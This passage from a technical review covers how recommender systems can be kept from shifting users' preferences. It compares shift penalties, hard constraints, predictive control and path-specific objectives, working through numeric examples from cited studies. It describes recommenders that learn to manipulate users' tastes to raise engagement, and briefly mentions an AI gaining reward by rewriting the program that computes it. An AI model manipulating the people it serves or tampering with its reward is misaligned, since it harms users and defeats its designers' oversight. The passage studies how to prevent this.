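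With penalty weight λ, A scores 8 − 10λ and B scores 5, so they tie at λ = 0.3. Any lower weight selects A, which breaks the limit, and any higher weight selects B, which causes no shift even though the limit allows some. A designer who can mix the policies does better by giving A to a random 20% of users. The average shift is then 2 and average engagement is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6, the highest any mixture can reach within the limit. A penalty cannot single out this mixture, because at λ = 0.3 every mixture of A and B scores 5.

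The multiplier update produces this mixture only as an average over training rounds. With a step size of 0.02, λ rises by 0.16 after each round with A and falls by 0.04 after each round with B. Starting from zero, it soon settles into a cycle of 0.28, 0.44, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.32. The recommender uses A in one round out of five and B in the other four, so its average shift over the cycle is exactly 2. But training ends with either A or B. To deploy the mixture, the designer has to save the policies from several rounds and choose among them at random.

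Suppose another policy, C, earns 5.5 with a shift of 2. If the platform has to give everyone the same policy, C is the best choice within the limit. But no penalty weight selects C, because it beats B only when λ is below 0.25 and beats A only when λ is above 0.3125. If C earned 6 instead, any weight between 0.25 and 0.5 would select it. A penalty can select C only if C earns at least 5.6, which is what the mixture of A and B with the same shift earns. In general, a penalty can select only policies that do at least as well as such mixtures.

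### Whose shift counts

The mixture that earns 5.6 shifts the preferences of one user in five by 10, which is five times the limit. A limit on the average shift allows this, so the designer has to decide whether it is acceptable.

| Limit | Largest share of users on A | Engagement | Largest shift for any user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift at most 2 | 20% | 5.6 | 10 |
| At most 5% of users shift by more than 2 | 5% | 5.15 | 10 |
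| No user shifts by more than 2 | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| No user shifts by more than 1 per step | 100% | 8 | 10 |

The last row assumes that A's shift builds up evenly over ten steps. A limit per step prevents sudden changes, and when the distance can be negative, it also stops a policy from offsetting bad steps with good ones. It doesn't prevent slow drift unless the total is also limited. A limit by probability controls how many users shift a long way, but not how far they shift. In the table, A could shift its 5% of users by 100 and still comply.

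To protect individuals, a limit on each user's preference shift has to apply to the shift that user undergoes after A is assigned. If the platform assigns A at random, every user has a 20% chance of a shift of 10, so each user's *expected* shift before the assignment is 2.

Constraints on rankings can also hold only on average. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) discusses rules that guarantee a minimum exposure to each group of items, such as each side of a political question. The rule can apply to every user or to the average across users. One efficient way to solve the average version chooses a ranking at random, so the guarantee holds only in expectation. A rule that requires an average of one opposing article per feed could therefore be met by putting ten in one feed out of ten and none in the others.

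De Pasquale and colleagues prefer to put fairness into the objective as a soft constraint rather than enforce it at every decision, since strict enforcement may greatly reduce short-term engagement and only the balance over time matters. This reasoning applies less well to preference shift, because a platform can make up for a week of one-sided exposure the following week but may not be able to restore a taste it has changed.

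### Planning ahead within a safe set

The Lagrangian method enforces a limit during training, on average. Model predictive control, a technique from engineering, checks the limit again at every decision. The safe set here contains all preference trajectories within the allowed distance of the reference. At each step, the recommender would:

1. Estimate the user's current preferences.
2. Use the user model to simulate what several sequences of future slates would do to the user.
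3. Discard the sequences that take the predicted preferences outside the safe set.
4. Pick the most engaging of the remaining sequences and show only its first slate.
5. Observe the user's choice, update the estimate and plan again.

Suppose a user's opinion lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation moves it a fifth of the way towards the stance recommended. The reference stays at 0.5, the safe set runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and engagement is the opinion multiplied by the stance. A user at 0.5 can receive an item with the most extreme stance, 1, which moves them to 0.6. While they are at 0.6, they can't receive an item with a stance above 0.6. The planner moves the user to this edge in one step and keeps them there, because engagement is 0.36 per step at the edge and 0.25 at the reference. When shifting a user's opinion increases engagement, a designer should expect the recommender to shift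 it as far as the constraint allows.

In the example, the limit also makes the planner counteract changes that the recommender did not cause. If a friend moves the user's opinion to 0.7, the planner can show only items with a stance of 0.2 or less, because no other item brings the opinion back to 0.6 in one step. At 0.8, no item does, so no plan satisfies the limit and the system needs a fallback.

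Planning also takes a lot of computation when choices are random and the user model is learned. Carroll and colleagues' policies choose among only six slates, but that gives 7,776 possible sequences over five steps, and the planner would have to simulate each one many times to estimate how often it leaves the safe set.

*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale et al., 2024) applies model predictive control to recommendation but does not limit preference shift. Its recommender shows everyone in a network the same item, and engagement falls as the squared gap between the item's stance and each user's opinion grows. The recommender plans 50 steps ahead, with the constraints that the stance must lie between 0 and 1 and that the plan must end at the most engaging set of opinions that would stay constant.

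Limiting the stance of recommendations keeps opinions between 0 and 1, which rules out the unlimited growth in Mariano and Frasca's examples, but opinions can still shift a lot. For example, suppose a user starts at 0.6 and their next opinion is always 63% current opinion, 27% recommendation and 10% initial opinion. By Sprenger and colleagues' formula for reachable opinions, a recommender can make this user's opinion settle anywhere between 0.16 and 0.89. To keep it within 0.1 of where it started, a constant recommendation would have to lie between about 0.46 and 0.74. A designer who knows how opinions move can therefore turn a limit on preferences into a limit on content, which is easier to audit.

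Sprenger and colleagues simulated 1,000 random networks of 20 users and compared the planner with a simple controller that always recommends the users' average opinion. The planner did better every time, but only slightly. They also measured how far each user's final opinion was from where it would have settled without recommendations. In the sparsest networks, the average shift was 0.5%, while the largest was 92.5% with the planner and 91.6% with the simple controller. Both controllers would therefore have met a 1% limit on the average shift. Each shift is a percentage of the user's opinion without recommendations, so the largest may reflect a small move by someone whose opinion was close to zero.

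In another simulation, one user held a fixed, extreme opinion of 0. The others began between 0.59 and 0.83 and ignored this user. Both controllers still drew the others towards the extreme, because a single item can please everyone only if everyone agrees, and the extreme user would not move. The planner's final mismatch between the item and the users' opinions was 57% better than the simple controller's, but its average shift was 24.9% greater. Final opinions always stayed within the range of the initial ones, but that range included the extreme opinion. Limiting how far opinions could shift from where they would have been in the network without recommendations would have addressed the problem directly.

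### Constrained training on a live platform

Constrained reinforcement learning already works at the scale of a large platform, though with limits on things other than preference shift. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue et al., 2023) describes a system built at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that maximizes watch time while keeping other responses, such as likes, shares and comments, from falling below set levels.

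In a public dataset of 68 million video views, people liked only 1.61% of the videos and commented on 0.24%, whereas every view produces a watch time. If training adds all these responses into one reward, watch time dominates it. Cai and colleagues therefore train a separate network for each response to predict its future total. They first train a policy for each response other than watch time, and then train the main policy to maximize watch time while staying close to those policies, as measured by KL divergence.

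With one other response, the ideal main policy has a simple form. It shows each video with a probability proportional to

π₂(video) · exp(*A*/λ)

where π₂ is the policy trained for the other response, *A* is the video's advantage in watch time and λ is the multiplier. Suppose π₂ shows video X 80% of the time and video Y 20%, and Y has an advantage of 1 over X. With λ at 10, the main policy shows Y 22% of the time. This rises to 40% with λ at 1 and 93% with λ at 0.25.

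In live tests, Cai and colleagues compared the method with two other policies, one trained on a weighted sum of watch time and interactions and one trained on interactions alone. The figures are changes relative to the platform's default ranking model.

| Training method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
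| Two-stage | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

On this platform, a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions counts as significant. The company put the two-stage method into full production, so training with several competing goals is practical.

The system is weaker evidence for hard limits. The formulas that update the policy contain the multipliers but not the required levels, and the multipliers stay fixed, so in practice the method is a penalty for departing from the other policies. Cai and colleagues gave every constraint the same multiplier and tried five values offline, from 0.1 down to 0.00001. In a footnote to the 2022 version, they write that they also fixed the multiplier in their weighted-sum comparison because they found it hard in practice to specify the constraint level that the update rule needs. A company that struggles to set a required number of shares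 will probably find it even harder to set a limit on preference shift.

Shares also appear in the logs, whereas preference shift has to be estimated with a user model, and a limit on it means little if that model is wrong. Changes in taste may also take weeks, but each training episode covers only one app session, and with a discount factor of 0.95, a response 60 videos later counts for less than 5% of its value.

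### Hard limits on preference change

Carroll and colleagues train with the penalized objective, not a constraint, although they describe their safe shifts as defining a "trust region within which behavior is safe". The weights determine the distance from the references, and nothing sets a limit on it. In their simulator, the long-horizon policy trained on engagement alone ended up 7.6 away from the initial preferences and 8.6 away from the natural shift, according to the scores they report. With the penalty, the distances were −0.9 and 0.7. A designer who wanted at most 0.5 from each reference would have had to adjust the weights and train again.

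"Trust region" means something different in reinforcement learning. In constrained policy optimization, the algorithm that Ge and colleagues adapt, it is the set of policies close enough to the current one for the next update to be reliable. Each update starts from the previous policy, so many small updates can still produce a policy that shifts preferences a long way.

Work from 2025 and 2026 that puts a hard limit on preference change is scarce. Mariano and Frasca's controllers use weights, as their latest paper also does. The clearest exception is a proposal by Kanwal and Tran, who would maximize an estimate of the user's well-being and admit only policies that meet several constraints. One of these, bounded influence, sets two limits on the distance Δ(*t*) between the preferences expected under the policy and those expected under a baseline policy:

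Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*

Suppose the horizon is ten steps, *B* is 100° and δ is 20°. The recommender could then hold a user 20° away from the baseline for five steps, or 10° away for all ten. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but Δ(*t*) measures the whole gap at step *t*, so the recommender could move the user by the full 20° in one step. Limiting the speed would require a cap on how much the gap changes from one step to the next.

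Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints limits how much the user would regret what happened, judging by their final preferences. Alone, it would allow a recommender to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the converted Bob has no regrets, so it has to be combined with the bounded influence constraint. They do not train or simulate a recommender under these constraints, and leave others to choose the distance, the baseline and both limits.

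A limit can also be too tight. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight objectives for systems that can influence preferences, and found that each one either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. A shift limit can have either problem, depending on its size. A designer could choose the limit by measuring the distance between two policies they already trust, such as random slates and a chronological feed. If those are 1.5 apart, a limit of 1 around random slates would forbid the chronological feed.

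## Scoring recommendations by preferences the system did not shape

With a penalty or a limit, the designer has to decide how much preference shift to accept. Another approach changes the reward so that shifting a user's preferences no longer increases it. The designer calculates engagement as if the recommender had not influenced how those preferences changed.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give a test in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* for when causing a shift can increase an agent's reward. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and nodes for the agent's decision and its reward. The agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to that thing and on to the reward. In their example, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online.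 The lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance, but not to control how many students fall ill, because the decision doesn't affect illness.

A recommender's slate can change the user's preferences, which in turn affect what the user clicks. Carey and colleagues remove this path from the reward by replacing actual clicks with a prediction of what the user would have clicked if their opinions had not changed. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had earlier formalized a similar idea from Chris Olah, in which an AI would maximize its reward signal while ignoring any effect that passes through the program that computes the signal. The AI would therefore gain nothing by rewriting that program.

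### Delicate and stable state

Farquhar and colleagues extend this approach to decisions over many steps. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence can easily do harm). Political views are an example, because there may be no ethical ranking of them to put into a reward, and a system that set out to change them could do damage. The designer writes an ordinary reward for the remaining parts, such as the cost of bandwidth.

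Removing the incentive to control a delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is *stable*, meaning that side effects of the system's ordinary behaviour are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves even when others try to influence them from many directions. The field experiment on X gives mixed evidence, since the algorithmic feed changed some people's policy priorities but not their partisanship.

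### Calculating the reward

The path-specific objective counts only the effects of a recommendation that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state. To train on it, a designer would:

1. Choose a default course for the user's preferences, such as the one they would follow under random slates.
2. Simulate what a candidate slate leads to, including the user's clicks, with preferences set to the default course at every step.
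3. Add up the engagement in the simulation and train the policy on the total.

Strictly, the path-specific effect is this total minus the total for a default slate. The default slate's total is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it doesn't change which slate is best.

A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), which critiques Carey and colleagues' proposal, gives an example with five posts in a row, each linking to the next. The user initially follows links to cat posts half the time and links to panda posts 40% of the time, but one panda post turns the user into a panda enthusiast who follows every later panda link.

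| Posts | Expected clicks, with actual opinions | Expected clicks, with original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender trained on engagement in the ordinary way would choose the pandas, while one trained on the last column chooses the cats and gets about half as many clicks. The reader describes this as a kind of myopia, because the recommender does not change opinions enough to maximize clicks.

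Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the path-specific total directly, because a user can't receive a slate and also keep the preferences they would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate it in simulation. Carey and colleagues suggest learning the click predictions from users who have each seen only one post, since no earlier recommendation could have influenced them. The same reader objects that this would leave very little training data. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane and Ward (2023) apply path-specific objectives to simple games, removing the paths that give an agent a reason to deceive.

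### How close this comes to a penalty

When the penalty weights sum to one, Carroll and colleagues' penalized reward counts only engagement under the reference preferences, not current engagement. In their 2024 paper, they group their method with that of Farquhar and colleagues under one objective, the "natural shifts reward", which scores each step by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing.

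The remaining difference is how the simulated user chooses. Suppose a user is a jazz fan according to the reference, the slate offers one jazz item and one football item, and fans pick their favourite 90% of the time. A jazz item scores 1 and a football item scores 0.

Under the path-specific objective, the simulated user chooses as a jazz fan, and the expected reward is 0.9 whatever the real user has come to like. In Carroll and colleagues' training, the user chooses with the preferences the policy has induced, and only the scoring uses the reference preferences. If the user has become a football fan, the expected reward falls to 0.1. The recommender can then gain 0.8 per step by turning the user back into a jazz fan, so its slates still affect reward by changing the user's preferences.

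A slate containing only jazz would score 1 under either method, so the difference matters only when slates give users a real choice, as the broad slates in Carroll and colleagues' simulation do.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system that has no incentive to change people's preferences from one that has an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because they don't want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. The path-specific objective gives the recommender no reason to push preferences in either direction, while the penalty, with weights that sum to one, gives it a reason to hold users near the reference.

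### The news simulation

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a small neural network chooses the article to show at the top. The user type's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in that type of article. That interest rises by 0.003, and the simulation rescales the user type's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1.

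These small changes add up. A type that is equally interested in all ten topics starts with an interest of 0.32 in each. Its interest in one topic rises to about 0.56 after 100 articles on that topic, and to about 0.95 after 500. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, these numbers are also the click probabilities.

The networks learn only from the current step, so the incentive to shift users' interests comes from the outer loop, which favours recommenders whose users have become easy to predict.

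Krueger and colleagues had tried to remove the incentive with *context swapping*. They ran the recommenders on parallel copies of the user population and moved each one to a different copy at every step, so that any gain from making users predictable went to the next recommender. They first tested this on a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, so a myopic agent should not cooperate. Agents trained with an outer loop often cooperated anyway, and context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of agents trained without the loop. With only ten agents and an outer loop that ran at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time despite the swapping.

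In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in interests when the outer loop was running. Krueger and colleagues think it works poorly in this setting because the copies of the population grow apart, so the best recommendations for one may not be best for another.

Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score that the outer loop uses. The networks still learned from real clicks, but the researchers calculated the score as if users' interests had followed a default course. They tested all three defaults they had suggested: random recommendations, an assumed drift and fixed initial interests. They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds and measured drift as the cosine distance between users' starting and current interests.

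All three defaults slowed the drift compared with the ordinary score, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, probably because the networks still learned from real clicks. Training took less than 15% longer.

Context swapping looked good at first only because constantly changing the users slowed learning. It also kept the networks from overfitting to one population, which eventually made them more accurate, and it ended with more drift.

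None of the methods noticeably affected how fast loyalty changed. Farquhar and colleagues intended this, since they consider it fair for a service to build loyalty by giving good recommendations. But in Krueger and colleagues' original runs, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Recommenders can still gain from such a change under the path-specific score, because it is designed to prevent only shifts in users' interests.

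### Influence without an incentive

Interests drifted even when the recommender chose topics at random, because random recommendations push each user type towards equal interest in all ten topics. An accurate recommender, whatever its incentives, shifts a type's interests faster because it keeps showing that type the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing an incentive does not make an unstable system safe. On a real platform, the content that most interests a user with certain views might also radicalize them.

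A penalty applies whatever causes the shift, but how well it handles this problem depends on the distance and the penalty weight. For the user type that starts with equal interest in all ten topics, one recommender shows a single topic 500 times, and another rotates through all ten, which keeps the user's interests about equal. The table gives the reward for the next recommendation, with starting interests as the reference.

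| Reward | Single topic | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Path-specific objective | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Carroll and colleagues' penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Carroll and colleagues' penalty, weight 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Carroll and colleagues' penalty, weight 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Penalty on squared distance, weight 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The path-specific objective and Carroll and colleagues' penalty with a weight of 1 give identical rewards here, because the recommender shows one item at a time and the user has nothing to choose between. Neither gives a higher reward for rotating topics. If the type starts out slightly keener on one topic, showing that topic every time gets the highest reward under both, and the type ends up fixated on it even though the fixation adds nothing to the reward.

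With a weight of 0.5, the penalty still rewards the fixation. Raising the weight above 1 makes rotation the better choice, but it also rewards the recommender for lowering current engagement. Penalizing the change in interests directly works at a weight of 1 without that drawback. Limiting the shift would also cover side effects, such as the gradual shortening of people's attention spans by a feed of short, fast videos in Kanwal and Tran's example.

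The two approaches also differ in how they treat a shift that has already happened. In Farquhar and colleagues' toy example, a person blocks a short cut. The long way round gives a reward of 1 and the short cut gives 10. An agent that makes a random move 10% of the time sometimes pushes the person aside by accident and then takes the short cut, so its average reward is 1.43. A recommender whose default course restarts from the user's current preferences would likewise gain reward from tastes it had shifted by accident, while a penalty measured from the initial preferences would lower its score for exploiting them.

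### When the default course misleads

Armstrong and Gorman argue that replacing the influenced preferences with the original ones may not remove the manipulation. They describe a game that matches new players with stronger opponents who carry expensive weapons, to make the newcomers want to buy those weapons. Suppose the designer scores each match by what the newcomer would have bought with their original opinion of the weapons. Losing to someone with an expensive mace raises the newcomer's opinion of maces, but it also teaches them how to fight with one.

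Almost all the players in the data who learned to use the mace also came to overrate it, so either opinion or skill could explain the purchases. If a model attributes them to skill, restoring the original opinion changes nothing, and the game keeps matching newcomers with mace owners. The same could happen with a recommender, because people who watch a lot of football both learn the players' names and come to like the sport.

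Carey and colleagues replied that they had never meant the absence of a control incentive to rule out influence as a side effect, and renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was more serious, because the system could learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

Scoring recommendations by a user's original preferences can cause harm even when the system predicts those preferences correctly. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, although he would rate each later step at −10. The change in his preferences does not raise the assistant's score and is a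 side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

Their clickbait example shows that ignoring changes in the user can also hide harm. Suppose clickbait scores 2 with a user who trusts the recommendations and 0 with one who has stopped trusting them, while an ordinary video always scores 1. If the first clickbait video destroys the user's trust, ten clickbait videos score 2 in total and ten ordinary videos score 10, so long-horizon engagement training avoids clickbait. A reward calculated as if the user still trusted the recommendations would give the ten clickbait videos 20 and so favor them. To prevent this, the designer would have to leave trust out of the delicate state, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty.

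## What the penalties cost in engagement and accuracy

A shift penalty reduces engagement by design, so a designer needs to know by how much. The most direct evidence comes from the simulated users on a circle. Carroll and colleagues trained four policies, long-horizon and myopic, each with and without the penalty. They trained the policies directly on the simulated users rather than on a learned model of them, then scored each policy on 1,000 trajectories using the users' real preferences.

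| Training | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under natural shift | Sum of the three scores | Distance from both references, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 7.42 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 16.15 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | 5.69 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | −0.22 |

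Each score is a total over one trajectory, averaged across the 1,000 trajectories. The logged trajectories lasted ten steps. If these did too, the highest possible value in each of the first three columns is 10. The last column can be calculated from the others, because the distance from a reference is engagement minus the score under that reference.

### How large the loss is

The penalty lowers long-horizon engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. A company that already profits from long-horizon training would therefore lose 30% by adopting it, while one that has only ever trained for the next click, without a penalty, would lose 7.5%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, which is fair only for the second company. Kuaishou, as noted above, treats a 0.1% change in watch time as significant.

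The percentage losses also depend on where the engagement scale has its zero. Engagement here is a cosine, so a disliked item counts as negative and a user who picked at random would score zero on average. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give an example of a click rule in which the chance of a click is ½ + ½ × (opinion × stance of the item). If users on the circle clicked by this rule, with engagement in place of the product, the same behaviour over ten steps would bring 8.75 clicks from the long-horizon policy without the penalty and 7.64 with it. The penalised policy would then get 13% fewer clicks than the unpenalised one, and only 3% fewer than the myopic policy.

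The distance from the initial preferences falls from 7.57 to −0.93 (the formula allows negative values). A negative distance means that the items people chose would have suited their original tastes better than their tastes at the time. Users' preferences had presumably drifted, as they do under random slates, while the policy kept offering items that also suited their original tastes. To users, the feed would feel slightly out of date. At the weights in this experiment, the negative distance adds about 0.3 to the policy's reward.

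With myopic training, the penalty raised engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. Myopic training does not plan for later engagement, so the rise is probably luck, and a designer should not count on it.

### What one weight setting can show

Carroll and colleagues summarize the results with the sum of the three scores. By that measure, the long-horizon policy without a penalty is 35% worse than the myopic one, which is 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon policy. But the penalized policies were trained to maximize this sum, so the penalized long-horizon policy's score of 16.05, against 6.33 without the penalty, mainly shows that the training algorithm optimized its reward. The separate scores are better evidence because a reader who distrusts one of the references can look at the other.

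The experiments used only equal weights, so there is no curve of engagement against distance, but the four policies give a rough idea of one. Moving from the long-horizon policy without a penalty to the penalized myopic policy lowers engagement by 1.29 and distance by 10.46, a loss of about 0.12 engagement per unit of distance removed. Moving from there to the penalized long-horizon policy lowers engagement by another 0.92 and distance by 5.91, or about 0.16 per unit. A designer willing to give up less than 0.12 engagement per unit of distance would therefore choose the long-horizon policy without a penalty, and one willing to give up more than 0.16 would choose the penalized long-horizon policy.

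The experiment set the penalty weight at one third, about twice the weight needed to prefer the most cautious of the four options. A lower weight might have achieved most of the reduction in distance with a smaller loss of engagement, but finding out would require training at other weights.

The simulator is designed so that changing users' preferences increases engagement, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that not every real setting has this property. In the simulator, long-horizon training produced 31% more engagement than myopic training. Where engagement varies less with users' preferences, a penalty would reduce engagement less and prevent less preference shift, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about any actual platform.

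A feed with no personalization would have been a useful comparison. It would produce about 4.5 over ten steps, based on the earlier figure of 0.45 per step for a user at 80° who receives an even mixture. The penalized policy's 5.28 is not far above that.

### Clicks and harm in a film catalogue

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, by Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, starts from real film ratings and penalizes harm instead of distance from a reference. The recommender never shows a harmful film. But a user who rejects its suggestion picks something from the whole catalogue, which does include harmful films, in proportion to how much each appeals to them. The recommender maximizes

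P(click) − λ · P(harm)

where λ is the penalty weight and

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × (harmful films' share of the catalogue's total appeal to the user)

If tastes never change, the recommender can't affect the last factor. It can then reduce harm only by getting more clicks, so showing the most appealing films is the best policy for every value of λ. A platform that adds a harm penalty but assumes its users' tastes are fixed will therefore make the same recommendations as before.

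In the full model, tastes move. At each step a user's new taste is a weighted average of their inherent taste (15%), the film they just watched (50% for an ordinary film, 25% for a harmful one) and their current taste. Chee and colleagues measure clicks and harm at the point where tastes settle, and compare four policies:

- The gradient policy takes into account how each recommendation changes where tastes will settle.
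- The alternating policy picks the best films for the current taste, works out where that taste would settle, and repeats.
- The static policy picks the best films for the inherent taste.
- The random policy picks any film.

They used the 100 most-rated films in each of five genres and 100 users from the MovieLens database. They counted a film as harmful if IMDB's parental guide rates it "severe" for violence, drugs or any of three other categories. They set λ to 100, so one percentage point of harm outweighs any possible gain in clicks. Each cell gives the chance of a click followed by the chance of harm, in percent.

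| Genre | Gradient | Alternating | Static | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81.0 / 5.5 | 77.4 / 7.0 | 77.8 / 7.1 | 48.7 / 16.2 |
| Adventure | 67.6 / 4.1 | 66.6 / 4.5 | 64.5 / 4.8 | 30.3 / 9.5 |
| Comedy | 71.7 / 4.5 | 68.4 / 5.4 | 64.5 / 6.2 | 30.6 / 11.6 |
| Fantasy | 64.9 / 3.4 | 66.2 / 3.4 | 60.3 / 4.0 | 22.3 / 8.2 |
| Sci-fi | 81.2 / 3.7 | 74.2 / 5.5 | 74.9 / 5.4 | 38.5 / 12.9 |

The gradient policy beats the others on both measures in every genre except fantasy, where the alternating policy gets more clicks for the same harm. Chee and colleagues report that the gradient policy wins in fantasy too. Their headline improvement of up to 77% compares the gradient policy with random recommendations in sci-fi, and its improvement over the static policy in that genre is 37%.

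The comparison doesn't show whether reducing harm lowers clicks, because none of the four policies maximizes clicks alone while accounting for how tastes change. The gradient policy gets more clicks than the static one because it plans for those changes, but a planner with λ set to zero might have got even more. The difference in clicks between the gradient policy and that planner would measure the penalty's effect.

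The goals of increasing clicks and reducing harm also largely coincide in this model, since each click on a suggestion avoids a choice that could be harmful. In the action genre, users of the static policy reject 22% of suggestions, and about 32% of what they choose instead is harmful. With the gradient policy, they reject 19%, and about 29% of what they choose instead is harmful. Nearly two thirds of the fall in harm comes from the extra clicks, and the rest comes from a change in users' tastes. In sci-fi, the extra clicks account for about four fifths of the fall.

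Chee and colleagues varied λ and found that the gradient policy's lead grows as λ rises. The other three policies recommend the same films whatever λ is, so their scores change only because a higher λ penalises the same recommendations more heavily.

### Engagement against polarization

De Pasquale and colleagues plot a trade-off curve, but for polarization rather than distance from a reference. Each of 100 simulated users has an opinion between 0 and 1 on a single topic. The recommender shows content with stance 1 to anyone above 0.5 and stance 0 to everyone else, and each item pulls the user's opinion towards its stance. Half the users start between 0.3 and 0.5 and half between 0.5 and 0.7, and the two groups drift to opposite ends. To counter this, the recommender shows an item with a random stance a fraction ε of the time. Over 200 runs of 30 steps, raising ε steadily reduced both polarization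 and engagement.

If few users cross the midpoint, average opinions eventually settle at 1 − ε/2 in one group and ε/2 in the other. Engagement is the opinion multiplied by the stance. With ε at 0.2, the gap between the groups shrinks by 20%, from 1 to 0.8, and average engagement falls by 18%, from 0.50 to 0.41. Random diversity thus loses a lot of engagement for the amount it narrows the gap, and De Pasquale and colleagues call it crude. They expect a better trade-off from a ranking that favors items with a new viewpoint that still match the user in other ways.

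The loss of engagement follows from the assumption that people engage with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with things that offend or enrage them, which could change the slope in either direction. Because engagement is modeled as a product, a user at 0 has zero engagement with everything, including content they fully agree with, so half of the polarized population contributes no engagement.

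Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that their recommender, which learns from clicks how users influence each other, greatly reduced polarization while engagement stayed high. Their penalty measures how far opinions are from neutral, not how far they have moved, so it can reward a large shift. In their example rules for a single user without friends on the platform, outside influences pull the user's opinion towards 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Recommendations pull equally hard, so the opinion settles halfway between 0.4 and the stance shown. Opinions from −0.2 to 0.2 count as neutral.

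| Stance shown | Opinion settles at | Chance of a click | Polarization penalty | Click chance minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| −1 | −0.3 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy turns the user against their own view. Compared with no penalty, it reduces clicks by 0.20 and moves the user's opinion by 0.7 instead of 0.3. The paper's algorithm improves recommendations in small steps and may settle on a local optimum, so it would probably not find this policy if it started from items the user agreed with.

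Curves of engagement against preference shift are hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026. Mariano and Frasca simulate a different trade-off, the performance lost by using only local information. Pinterest's *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) plots a similar curve, but between two business metrics, saves (which Pinterest calls repins) and a type of impression labelled P2P. It varies the weight between them and plots the results for each group of users.

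In these offline tests, the right weight raised saves by up to 10% for casual users. For core users, only one value of the weight improved both metrics over the production system. If a shift penalty behaves similarly, using one weight for everybody would hurt performance much more for some users than for others, and an average like the 30% above would not show the difference.

### A test on Facebook

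The only live experiment covered here comes from an earlier paper, *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies a recommender that keeps updating its estimate of a user who drifts slightly towards whatever they already like. It proves that, under mild conditions, the estimate never settles and the vector representing the user keeps growing in magnitude. In simulations, the predicted chance that the user would like an item moved close to 0 or 1. Even when problematic items made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, a user with some taste for them received more and more of them.

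Facebook then tested a remedy on its video recommender for three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group. A classifier flagged videos that probably contained borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allow. When these videos had averaged over 25% of a treated user's recommendations for a week, the company multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1. The treated users saw progressively less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

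Facebook's summary gives the rise as 2%, not "up to 2%". Kalimeris and colleagues are more careful and call their evidence on trade-offs preliminary. The test measured what people saw and did, so it can't show whether their tastes changed. It also covered only people whose feeds were already heavy with one sort of video. They may have been getting more of it than they wanted, so the limit may simply have corrected bad recommendations. Nothing suggests that a penalty on every shift for every user would have the same effect.

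### Engagement and accuracy can part ways

A recommender can lose engagement without predicting any worse. In Carroll and colleagues' method, the penalty changes only which slates the policy shows, not the networks that predict choices.

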